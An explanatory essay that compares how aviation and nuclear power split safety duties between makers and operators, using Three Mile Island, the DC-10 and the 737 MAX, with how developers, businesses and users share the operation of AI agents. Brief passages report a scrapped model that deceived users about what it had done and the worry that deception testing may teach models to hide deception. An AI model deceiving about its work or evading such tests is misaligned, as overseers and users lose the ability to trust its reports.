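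According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, if a pilot inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA's staff remove identifying details and destroy the original reports. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the reporting system had received over 2.3 million reports and sent out more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026. It cannot order anyone to act on an alert. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports of a mistake does not necessarily mean crews are making it more often.

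Nearly all the reports come from people who run flights. Of the 8,846 that arrived in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, and private pilots and flight attendants sent most of the rest. From 2014 to 2023, fewer than a quarter of the alerts concerned aircraft systems, avionics or engines, while more than half were about airports, navigation or air traffic control. Over the same ten years, NASA's staff ran 43 database searches for airlines and one for an aircraft manufacturer. Makers can search the public database themselves, so that count probably understates their interest. Still, the system seems to help operators learn from one another much more than it informs designers.

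### Safety management reached the airlines first

A safety management system is a formal way for a company to look for hazards, assess the risks, and check that its precautions work. In an example invented by the FAA, a badly calibrated tool on a production line leaves some aircraft with a slight flight-control problem. An airline's pilots notice it and tell their managers, who report the hazard to the maker. The maker traces it to the tool, works out which delivered aircraft it affects, and sends every operator maintenance instructions. The FAA argues that without such a system at both companies, they might never connect the pilots' complaints with the tool.

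American airlines had to have these systems years before makers did. In 2009 the FAA asked whether it should require them of airlines, makers, repair stations and training schools. In 2010 Congress ordered a rule for airlines and set a deadline, and the FAA put the others aside to meet it. The FAA published the airline rule in January 2015, and by 2018 every airline under the rule had an acceptable system. An advisory committee with industry members had recommended in October 2014 that design and production companies have them too, but the FAA required this only after Congress told it to in December 2020, following the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

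The FAA published the wider rule on 26 April 2024, and it took effect on 28 May. It covers companies that build a product under a type certificate they hold or license, companies that license their designs to other builders, charter and commuter airlines, and air tour companies. It excludes firms that make only parts, and foreign makers whose designs the FAA has validated, such as Airbus, though European rules for makers had applied since March 2023. Existing American makers have until May 2027 to put their systems into operation, so there is no record yet for judging the requirement.

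The FAA said it included these companies because they are "closest to the hazards" and know most about their own operations and products. It also cited a mandate from Congress, NTSB recommendations, and international standards. The first reason applied to makers just as well in 2015, and the delay seems to have had more to do with the order in which Congress acted. The evidence of benefit is modest. The FAA identified several accidents involving design or production that a maker's system might have prevented or made less serious, but it put no figure on the benefits and called the feedback from companies in its voluntary programme anecdotal.

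The 2024 rule also requires a company that finds a hazard to notify the other organisations that contribute to the safety of its products or services, and to have a process for investigating the notices it receives. Earlier requirements dealt mainly with hazards inside a single organisation.

### Certification or experience?

Airlines have a very good safety record. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 551 airliner accidents worldwide from 2020 to 2024, with about 12 fatal accidents a year. US airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*.

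The usual explanation for aviation's safety, as Hayes and Skogstad summarise it, is a strong ethos of compliance and certification combined with redundant design. The FAA expects each safety-critical system to run for more than a billion flight hours, on average, before it fails. Nobody can test that directly, because a single system would have to run without failure for over 114,000 years. Engineers therefore test the components and multiply their probabilities of failure. If one component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, and a second with the same failure rate does the same job independently, the chance that both will fail is 1 in 100 million. In this explanation, most of the credit goes to the maker, who builds in the redundancy, and to the regulator, who checks the calculation. Airlines contribute by complying with the rules.

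Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that this calculation does not justify people's confidence in it. The multiplication works only if components fail independently, but a flock of birds can hit both engines, and an exploding engine can endanger the whole aircraft. Engineers also test whether an engine can survive swallowing a bird by running it at full power and firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, but they still disagree about how many birds to use, of what kind and at what speed. Small doubts that would not matter for most machines become serious when the claim is about a billion hours.

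Yet the predictions have generally proved right. Downer argues that this is because the FAA in practice judges a new airliner by the service record of the older ones it resembles. This works because makers change their designs very slowly. Electronic flight controls and composite materials both save weight and therefore fuel, but makers put them in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Airlines fly these similar designs for enormous numbers of hours, which reveals rare faults that no test would find. Investigators trace the faults and makers correct them, and the lessons still apply to the next design because it is much like the last. Makers corrected such a fault after two Comet airliners broke up in 1953 and 1954 because stress had cracked the metal at the corners of their square windows.

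His counter-example is Concorde, which had a new shape, new alloys and a much higher cruising speed and altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in the crash near Paris in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is weak evidence, since an aircraft ten times safer would still have had roughly a one in ten chance of crashing at least once in that many flights. The case is better evidence that people can learn little about the reliability of a design that flies so seldom.

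Downer gives makers much of the credit for aviation safety. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, on the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, he writes that if any one organisation deserves the credit, it is Boeing. For decades its managers gave up profitable innovations for reliability. No regulator could have forced them to, because no rule can define exactly when a "light modification" becomes a new design. But the maker's restraint is only part of his explanation. Airlines accumulate the flight experience, and makers can learn from failures only if airlines report them and investigators find the causes. His argument therefore credits this exchange of information at least as much as it credits the maker.

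It also covers only part of the record. Downer notes that airliners now rarely crash because of unreliable equipment, so most of the remaining accidents have other causes. In 1974, the TWA crew flew a working aircraft into a mountain. Stable designs also can't explain the gap Perrow noted between African and American accident rates, since airlines in both places buy much the same aircraft. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*, the third report of a ten-year study for Congress, credits operational practices and workforce professionalism alongside technology and regulation.

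If Downer is even partly right, aviation's safety record will be hard to match for products that change quickly, because each large change makes past experience less useful. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts on aviation safety and AI. One said that companies that make aircraft components are "not into a release 5.14 and then 5.15 the next day", and worried that AI suppliers would release new versions before regulators had time to see how the last one performed in service.

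### Sorting aviation's features

American law has kept the businesses of building aircraft and running airlines separate since 1934. Imagining a company that builds aircraft and flies all of them itself helps show which of the features that make aviation error-avoiding depend on that separation.

| What the feature depends on | Features |
|---|---|
| The maker | Redundant systems; slow changes to designs; a factory that builds what the FAA approved; usable manuals |
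| The airline | Crew training above the minimum; careful maintenance; dispatchers who share responsibility for releasing a flight; analysis of its own flight data |
| Separate companies, watched by a third party | Fault reports from many airlines about the same design; customers who can buy elsewhere; airworthiness directives based on airlines' complaints as well as the maker's own findings; investigators who can weigh one company's account against the other's |

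The combined company could keep everything in the first two rows, and could even do some of it better, since its pilots and designers would work for the same managers. The FAA could still order it to repair its aircraft, but would lose a useful source of complaints, because the company would have to report its own design faults. A separate airline has good reason to report them, since it loses money when an aircraft is out of service and benefits if the maker turns out to be responsible.

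NASA's reporting system does not fit neatly into any row. It depends on a third party that pilots trust, but not on makers and airlines being separate. The warning that failed to get through in 1974 should have gone from one airline to another, and pilots at a company that built its own aircraft would have just as much reason to fear their employer and the FAA.

Separating makers from airlines also has a drawback. An airline learns most of what it knows about how an aircraft behaves from the maker's manuals and training proposals, and it has no easy way to discover what the maker left out.

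## What happens when a maker's knowledge does not reach the operator?

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the DC-10 crash near Paris and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, people on the maker's side knew of a danger that the crews did not. Each time, an early explanation blamed the people who had handled the equipment. These explanations were partly true, so the accidents are a good test of how far an operator's record can be trusted.

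### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water under high pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer kept the pressure steady, and a relief valve on the tank opened if the pressure rose too far. On 28 March 1979 the supply of water that carried heat away from the reactor failed, the pressure rose, and the valve opened. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The crew thought the valve had closed, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours.

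As the pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level there rose even though the system was losing water. The crew had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam the pressure can surge, so they cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had left the water running.

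Eighteen months earlier, a crew had done the same thing at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock and Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the crew turned off the emergency water. After about 20 minutes they realised what was happening and closed a backup valve. The plant was running at only 9% power, and there were no serious consequences.

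Babcock and Wilcox investigated the incident. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, describes two memos from November 1977. In the first, an engineer named Kelly noted that the crew had stopped the emergency water without regard to the pressure, and suggested new guidelines. He asked his superiors for their thoughts but not for a decision. Nine days later a colleague named Walters replied, rather sarcastically, that the crew had responded correctly given their training. Walters had checked with the training department, but he still assumed that the pressure and the water level would move in the same direction during a leak, even though they had just moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse.

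A senior engineer at the company tried again 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, urging it in the strongest terms to send crews clear instructions, but it sent none. The commission said this warning "fell between the cracks". An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had also seen the problem, but nobody told the other power companies. Babcock and Wilcox also had not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants.

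The knowledge was first held up inside the maker. Some of its engineers understood the danger, but the people who trained the crews did not.

Several investigations concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The commission agreed that the crew's actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but thought this explained little. The crew's training had barely covered serious accidents, and the written procedures could easily have been read as telling them to do what they did. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and some important indicators were out of sight. The commission held the power company, its suppliers and the regulator responsible, and was convinced that such an accident was "eventually inevitable". The power company had ignored a warning from one of its own control-room operators, who complained about the room's design after an incident in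 1978.

Derivan thinks the commission still let the maker off lightly. He counts about a dozen people at two plants who made the same choice, and says anyone who did otherwise in the maker's certification exam would have failed. He suspects that investigators held back because the plant's owner and Babcock and Wilcox were about to go to court. He has no direct evidence of that motive, and the commission did say the suppliers shared the crew's lack of understanding. His account of the training is much better supported, because Walters's memo confirms it from inside the company.

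The main reason to think a better crew could have saved Three Mile Island is that his own crew at Davis-Besse found its leak in 20 minutes, while the Three Mile Island crew took more than two hours. But the Davis-Besse reactor had been running at 9% power, so it had much less heat to remove, and mistakes did less harm while the crew worked out what was wrong.

### The DC-10's cargo door

The rear cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 opened outwards, so cabin pressure pushed against its latches. An electric motor drove four latches shut. A ground worker then pulled down a handle, which slid a pin behind each latch, closed a small vent in the door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. The handle was not supposed to move unless the latches were fully closed, and until it did, the open vent was supposed to keep the cabin from pressurising. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*,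 a cargo hatch blew off during certification tests in 1970, and the FAA ordered the company to correct the problem.

On 12 June 1972 a ground worker in Detroit could not close the cargo door handle on an American Airlines DC-10, so he forced it with his knee. He pointed out to a mechanic that the door's vent was slightly crooked, but the mechanic let the aircraft go. The crew saw no warning light. At about 11,750 feet, near Windsor in Ontario, the door came off. The cabin floor above it partly collapsed, cutting or jamming control cables that ran through the floor. The pilots managed to land, and all 67 people on board survived, 11 with minor injuries.

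The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) describes tests in which about 120 pounds of force on the handle bent the mechanism enough to make an unlocked door look locked, and could also turn off the warning light. The worker's error and the pilots' belief that the door was safe were therefore both forced errors of the kind Perrow described.

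McDonnell Douglas had known for some time that the latch motors could fail, because three airlines had reported it. Two weeks before the accident, it sent out a service bulletin recommending heavier wiring. The stated reason was that ground staff were having to latch doors by hand, "resulting in flight delays". Nothing in the bulletin suggested that an airline could lose an aircraft. American was not required to make the change and had not done so.

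The NTSB asked the FAA to require a door that could not look locked unless it was, and vents to protect the floor. FAA staff had begun preparing an airworthiness directive, which would have made changes compulsory. Then the head of the FAA, John Shaffer, spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), they agreed that a directive was unnecessary. The company would send out bulletins instead. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s*, it maintained that Windsor was an isolated incident. Shaffer told the NTSB that complete venting might not be feasible.

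Shaffer later defended the decision, arguing that a bulletin works as well as a directive. But Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* cites congressional records showing that several aircraft were still unmodified eight months later. Soon after Windsor, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the door, had warned in a memo that the design could lead to the loss of an aircraft. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, a company blog post, says the memo never reached McDonnell Douglas, but other accounts contradict this.

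On 3 March 1974, the same type of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after it left Paris. The floor collapsed and cut the cables to the tail, and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas tried to blame the baggage handler who had closed the door. He said it had closed normally, and tests on a similar door showed that this was possible. The aircraft lacked a support plate that the company had introduced after Windsor to stop people from forcing the handle. Time reported that the company should have fitted the plate at the factory, and that three inspectors had signed records showing it as fitted.

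Some of the faults were on the operator's side. Somebody had done a later modification incorrectly, and nobody checked the pins through the window in the door. But the window was too small for an easy check, and the baggage handler could not read the instructions, which were in English.

The French commission of inquiry found that the underlying factor was the badly engaged latch, which the design had made possible. The risks had been evident since Windsor, and the commission recommended that regulators issue directives whenever safety is at serious risk, whatever the cost. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, is certain that corrective measures could have prevented the crash. The FAA is less sure that a directive would have helped, since the aircraft's records already showed the work as done. That doubt is reasonable for the support plate, but a directive that also required vents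 might have kept the floor intact after the door came off.

Within four days of the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to make the changes in the bulletins. In 1975 it required stronger or better-vented floors on all wide-body airliners. It did not review other aircraft's cargo doors until 1989, when a door tore off a United Airlines Boeing 747 near Hawaii and nine passengers died. A similar door had opened on a Pan Am 747 two years earlier, and the NTSB listed the slow response of Boeing and the FAA to that incident among the contributing causes of the United accident.

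Bryce McCormick, the captain over Windsor, had prepared for a similar emergency. He was worried that the DC-10 had no manual backup for its controls, so he had spent hours in a simulator learning to steer it with the engines, according to Smithsonian magazine. Another captain might have lost the aircraft. But McCormick also still had two of his four elevator cables, which control whether the nose points up or down, and no passengers were on the part of the floor that fell. The Turkish aircraft had a fuller cabin and a different seating layout, and its pilots had no working cables to the tail, so practice with the elevator controls would not have helped them.

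Many airlines made the changes voluntarily and retrained their ground staff, which suggests that a careful operator could reduce the risk once it had the information. But Turkish Airlines had records from the manufacturer that gave it no reason to look for a missing plate.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To make the MAX feel like the older model, Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down in normal flight, and again after the pilots corrected it.

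Airlines wanted to move their pilots from the old model to the new one without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training agreed, without knowing that Boeing had made the software much more powerful. When the Indonesian airline Lion Air asked about simulator training in 2017, Boeing talked the airline out of it.

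Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not respond in time if MCAS activated by mistake. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to such an activation and considered the result catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report of September 2020. Federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond in four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the session.

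On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, who could not hold the nose up. All 189 people on board died. Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots of an existing procedure for a tail surface that moves on its own. That December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, and 157 people died.

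In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said the pilots had not completely followed the procedures in some cases. That September, the NTSB published a report examining the assumptions behind those procedures. Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the tail moved, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it. On the real flights, that failure also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to deal with all of this at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, its management's lack of openness, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

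The day before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, a different crew flying it met the same fault. With help from an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. But they did not record in the maintenance log that they had switched off the motor or that the control column had shaken, so the next crew did not learn what had worked. This time the failure to pass on information was within the airline. Indonesian investigators also criticised Lion Air's maintenance and how the final crew worked together.

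The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the motor, but they had left the engines at take-off power, and the aircraft was soon going so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. The NTSB later objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's performance. The NTSB had itself criticised Boeing in 2019, so its objection is hard to dismiss as a defence of an American manufacturer.

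### A fault the crew could not have seen

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The seats next to it were empty, and nobody died. According to the NTSB's final report, published in 2025, workers at Boeing's factory opened the plug so others could repair rivets, then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody recorded the removal, so the plug was not inspected afterwards. Only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had opened such a plug before, and that person was on holiday.

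The NTSB found that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA had not dealt effectively with repeated problems of this kind. The airline could not practically have noticed the missing bolts, because the cabin wall covered the plug. It had stopped using the aircraft for long flights over water after a pressurisation warning came on during three earlier flights, but investigators found that the warning was unrelated to the plug.

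In this case, nobody could plausibly blame the crew, who landed safely. The cockpit door burst open in the rush of air, as Boeing had designed it to, but neither Boeing nor anyone else had told the pilots that it would.

Downer calls a failure a "rational accident" when it follows from a reasonable but mistaken belief about how a technology works. From the early evidence, he thought the door plug failure was a more ordinary kind of accident, and he attributes the 737 MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings. By his definition, the Davis-Besse incident may have been a rational accident, since hardly anyone had understood how the water level would behave. Three Mile Island fits the definition much less well, because by then several engineers had explained the danger in writing.

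### Errors on the operator's record

Judging these industries by counting operators' mistakes would leave out the makers' part in them. Two crews turned off emergency water after the maker had taught them to protect the pressurizer. A ground worker forced the handle of a door whose design let it look locked when it wasn't. Pilots were slow to follow a procedure, but the maker had left the software out of the manual.

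The count also depends on who writes the report. Derivan recalls that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional office disliked Davis-Besse's account of its 1977 event because the account did not call turning off the water an error. The colleague who wrote most of it had been in the control room and believed the crew had followed their training. Meshkati (1991), in *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents*, quotes Perrow on why such wording matters: blaming operators "preserves the system".

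A good accident record can be just as misleading. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017, a year in which no passenger jet anywhere had a fatal crash. By that measure, aviation had never looked better at avoiding errors, but the software was already flying without the pilots' knowledge. Confidential reporting could not reveal the problem then, because pilots cannot report a fault in a system they have never heard of. They could report it after the Lion Air crash, and in November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash, one American captain complained to NASA's reporting system that the manual was "almost criminally insufficient".

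Operators still differ in ways that affect safety. McCormick's practice in the simulator helped to save his passengers, and Lion Air might have kept its aircraft on the ground if the previous crew had written a fuller log entry. It is harder to say how much a better operator would have helped in the accidents themselves, because the crews who coped usually had another advantage, such as a reactor at low power, working cables or an extra pilot. American airlines flew the 737 MAX without a crash, but no American crew is known to have faced the same false activation of MCAS, so the airlines' record doesn't show that their crews would have handled it better.

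## Who operates a frontier AI model?

Boeing wrote the 737 MAX's manual and Lion Air kept the aircraft's maintenance log, so investigators could tell which company had left something out. This is harder with an AI model, because the company that trained it often also runs it for customers. Operating a model involves several jobs, which different parties may do. They include hosting the model (running it on suitable computers), setting its standing instructions, giving it access to accounts and data, giving it tasks, watching what it does, stopping it if necessary, updating it, and investigating its failures.

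Who does these jobs depends on how the model reaches its users. A developer can use the model inside its own company or put it in a consumer product, such as OpenAI's Dots or Meta's Muse, personal agents that work through a user's email and other accounts. Another business can build a product on the model through an API. The developer can also publish the weights so that others can run the model.

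| Job | Inside the developer | Developer's consumer product | Business building through an API | Open weights run by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Developer | Developer | Developer or a cloud company | Deployer or a hosting company |
| Standing instructions | Developer | Developer; the user can change many defaults | Developer sets the limits; the business sets the rest | Deployer, on top of the developer's training |
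| Access and permissions | Developer | User | Business, sometimes its users | Deployer |
| Tasks | Developer's staff | User, and sometimes the agent | Business and its users | Deployer and its users |
| Watching | Developer | Developer and user | Mainly the business; the developer looks for misuse | Deployer |
| Stopping | Developer | Developer or user | Developer or business | Deployer, for its own copy only |
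| Updating | Developer | Developer | Developer for the model; business for its product | Deployer, if it chooses |
| Investigating | Developer | Mainly the developer | Both, each with part of the evidence | Deployer |

The developer's share shrinks from left to right, but it is still large with an API. A bank that builds an assistant through an API decides what the assistant is for, but does not run the underlying model and sees only part of how the model works.

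Even within the developer, different people do different jobs. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff in research, product, safety and legal departments use it to coordinate. An employee who sets an agent to work may not have helped train it or build the system that monitors it.

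### Standing instructions

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping someone cause a catastrophe. System-level rules come next, and OpenAI can add them for particular products or age groups. The instructions of the business that builds on the API, which OpenAI confusingly calls the "developer", rank below these, followed by the user's. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model may drop them when the context suggests it. For example, it may swear when a user asks it to play a realistic pirate.

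OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found the ranking essentially unchanged. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, businesses direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that most of the rules are defaults, which businesses and users can change. For example, a bank can limit its assistant to mortgages, and a customer can ask it for shorter answers.

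However, OpenAI can add system messages that the bank does not know about, and the bank may not see the reasoning that the model produced before it answered. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes of this kind in its own consumer products, but it only encourages businesses on the API to do the same. The bank is still better informed than the pilots who had never heard of MCAS, because OpenAI publishes the root rules that its system messages must follow.

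OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec, or teach a model something nobody intended. Whoever writes the instructions therefore depends on someone else to notice when the model doesn't follow them.

The host may also be a separate company. Anthropic (2024) offered Claude through Vertex AI, which Google hosts and manages, and disclaimed responsibility for Vertex in its terms. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* also requires the company's customers to follow "Third-Party Model Terms". A business can therefore have to follow one company's rules for the computers and another's for the model.

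### Access, tasks and supervision

OpenAI runs the model behind its Dots agents, and the user decides which accounts each agent can reach. Each agent has its own cloud computer and runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose that model after scrapping a newer one that regularly deceived users about what it had done. According to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026), Dots can sign in to websites with stored passwords, and American subscribers can let ChatGPT complete purchases they approve.

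OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for whatever Dots do on their behalf. Users must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions and messages, and monitor their accounts. If the agent makes a mistake with a payment, users must promptly report it to the bank or payment company.

Users will find this difficult because the agent does not always wait for instructions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. The user grants access and approves the request, but the agent finds the task and works out how to do it. When the journalist Casey Newton tried a Dot, it helped complete an insurance broker's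 form by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton would have had to repeat much of that work to check it properly.

*ChatGPT agent*, an OpenAI help page for another of the company's agents, lists safeguards that include confirmations before high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. OpenAI also monitors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, but it still advises users to monitor the agent themselves. Perrow's warning about people who mainly watch automatic equipment applies here, because users seem likely to stop paying close attention to an agent meant to save them that effort.

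A company that buys agents for its staff can take over some of this supervision, much as an airline supervises its crews. OpenAI turned Dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, where administrators can suspend users and see logs of what they do. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, a business's agents need human approval by default before they change any data, but the person who sets up an agent can relax this. For Presence, an agent that talks to a business's customers, OpenAI lists preparations that look more like an airline's, including permissions, rules for handing a conversation to a person, simulations, acceptance tests and a staged launch.

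Businesses that build on an API accept a wider responsibility. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate enough for its purpose. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* make customers responsible for all activity on their accounts and require them to warn their own users to check factual statements. These contracts show what the developers want their customers to do, but they are much weaker evidence that customers do it or are able to.

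Stopping an agent is usually easier, since both sides can do it. A user can withdraw the agent's access or pause its scheduled tasks. OpenAI's services agreement lets the company suspend a business that breaks its policies, or suspend access to stop a security emergency, without notice if necessary. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a clause in which Anthropic reserves a similar right.

OpenAI is less specific about investigations. Its service terms state where users should take a payment error, but not who should find out why the agent made it. The evidence is also divided between a business, which knows what its product did and whom it harmed, and OpenAI, which may hold the hidden reasoning. Under the services agreement, OpenAI may not use a customer's content to improve its services unless the customer agrees, though it may freely use any feedback the customer sends. This protects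 confidential data, but it also means that the records of a failure don't automatically reach the people who could correct the model. Airlines, by contrast, routinely report faults to aircraft makers.

### Which organisation has to be reliable?

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich makes the fullest argument for looking to the deployer. He starts from the premise that a human organisation deploys every AI system. He argues that in dangerous work, the organisation and the system together must meet the standards of high reliability theory. They must study near misses, keep a few people constantly aware of what the system is doing, and let anyone halt operations.

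Dietterich compared two uses of face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but they also had 2,451 false alarms, which were 91.3% of all alerts. Dietterich did not know the force's procedures, but he thought it could manage this safely if staff checked every alarm, looked for patterns in the errors and kept the list of warrants up to date. The second use was a proposal to put face recognition in American officers' body cameras. An officer facing someone who may be armed cannot stop to check an alarm. Much the same technology could be acceptable in one organisation and dangerous in another, and Dietterich concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable.

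This argument has merit, but it rests on two cases, one of them hypothetical. It also leaves much of the work to the builders. Dietterich wants AI systems that monitor themselves for anomalies, that people can understand and predict, and that can halt operations if the human team grows complacent, and a police force could not add most of these features to a product it had bought.

Dietterich's premise also fits personal agents poorly. Someone with a ChatGPT subscription is not an organisation and cannot keep a team monitoring the agent. By his rule, either the developer would have to supply the missing reliability or nobody should use such an agent for high-risk work.

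In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) also begin with the place where people use the AI. They apply normal accident theory to the whole system around it and note that the owner, operator, manufacturer and designer may all share the blame when it fails, but they don't choose between them. Their most useful idea here is practical drift, in which everyday practice gradually departs from written procedure as people look for quicker ways to work. An employee who tires of approving an agent's every change and switches the approvals off would be an example.

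Writers who worry about catastrophes usually expect the developer to be the reliable organisation. They point out that even developers do not fully understand their models, and that an accident can happen before anyone deploys a model. OpenAI researchers once reversed the sign of a reward by mistake while tidying up code, and overnight the model they were training began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. No deployer could have prevented this, because the model was still in training.

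*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds AI developers to the standards of a refinery. A well-run refinery routinely accepts, from any single source, roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. It may shut down the whole plant over a serious risk it cannot reduce. For AI, the engineer uses a 2023 survey of experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The engineer writes that a mature industry faced with such a figure would halt operations at once.

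There is a simple argument that developers are the operators, though the engineer does not make it. If the danger lies in creating a superintelligent system, the laboratory that creates it is the equivalent of the plant. The essay also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones, such as a rarely used valve that is stuck open, which no one notices until they urgently need to close it. Training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive without being caught, turning an evident failure into a hidden one. A bank that receives the finished model would struggle to detect that hidden failure.

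The aviation researcher James Higgins makes a similar assumption, with less at stake, when he compares AI companies with the early airlines, which each worked on safety separately. He never explains why AI companies should count as airlines rather than aircraft makers. He proposes a button in every AI interface that would report unsafe results to both the company and a shared safety organisation. Ordinary users would do the reporting that pilots do in aviation, but users have no comparable training and may not notice that an answer is wrong.

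Much of this disagreement arises because the writers have different accidents in mind. Dietterich is thinking about an officer who trusts a false alarm, and the engineer about the end of humanity. An organisation's procedures could prevent the officer's mistake, but customers' care makes no difference if a developer loses control of a model during training.

### A product its maker keeps running

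Once an airline receives an aircraft, it decides when to modify it, unless the FAA orders a change. A business using a model through an API never receives the model itself, so the developer can change it overnight for every customer. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to tell a customer about an update only if it materially reduced what the service could do. The customer then had five business days to give notice if it wanted to leave. OpenAI did not have to warn customers about updates that made the model more capable or just different. Developers often let businesses stay on a dated version for a while, but the developers decide when to retire it.

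This helps safety because a developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can correct it for everyone at once, whereas McDonnell Douglas had to persuade each airline to modify its DC-10s.

A new fault can spread just as fast, and an update can make a customer's precautions obsolete. The South Wales police had about ten false alarms for each correct match. A force that organised its checks around that ratio would need to know if an update from its supplier doubled it.

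Open-weight models don't have this problem, because the deployer decides when to replace its copy. But their developer is in one respect even further removed from the product than Boeing is, because it may not know who has downloaded the model. Boeing knows which airlines have its aircraft and can send them bulletins.

### The agent as crew

The customer's staff operate most software, but an AI agent does the work of a crew itself. It reads the screen, chooses a tool and decides what to do next. OpenAI wants its models to do more of this work, and writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that they need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

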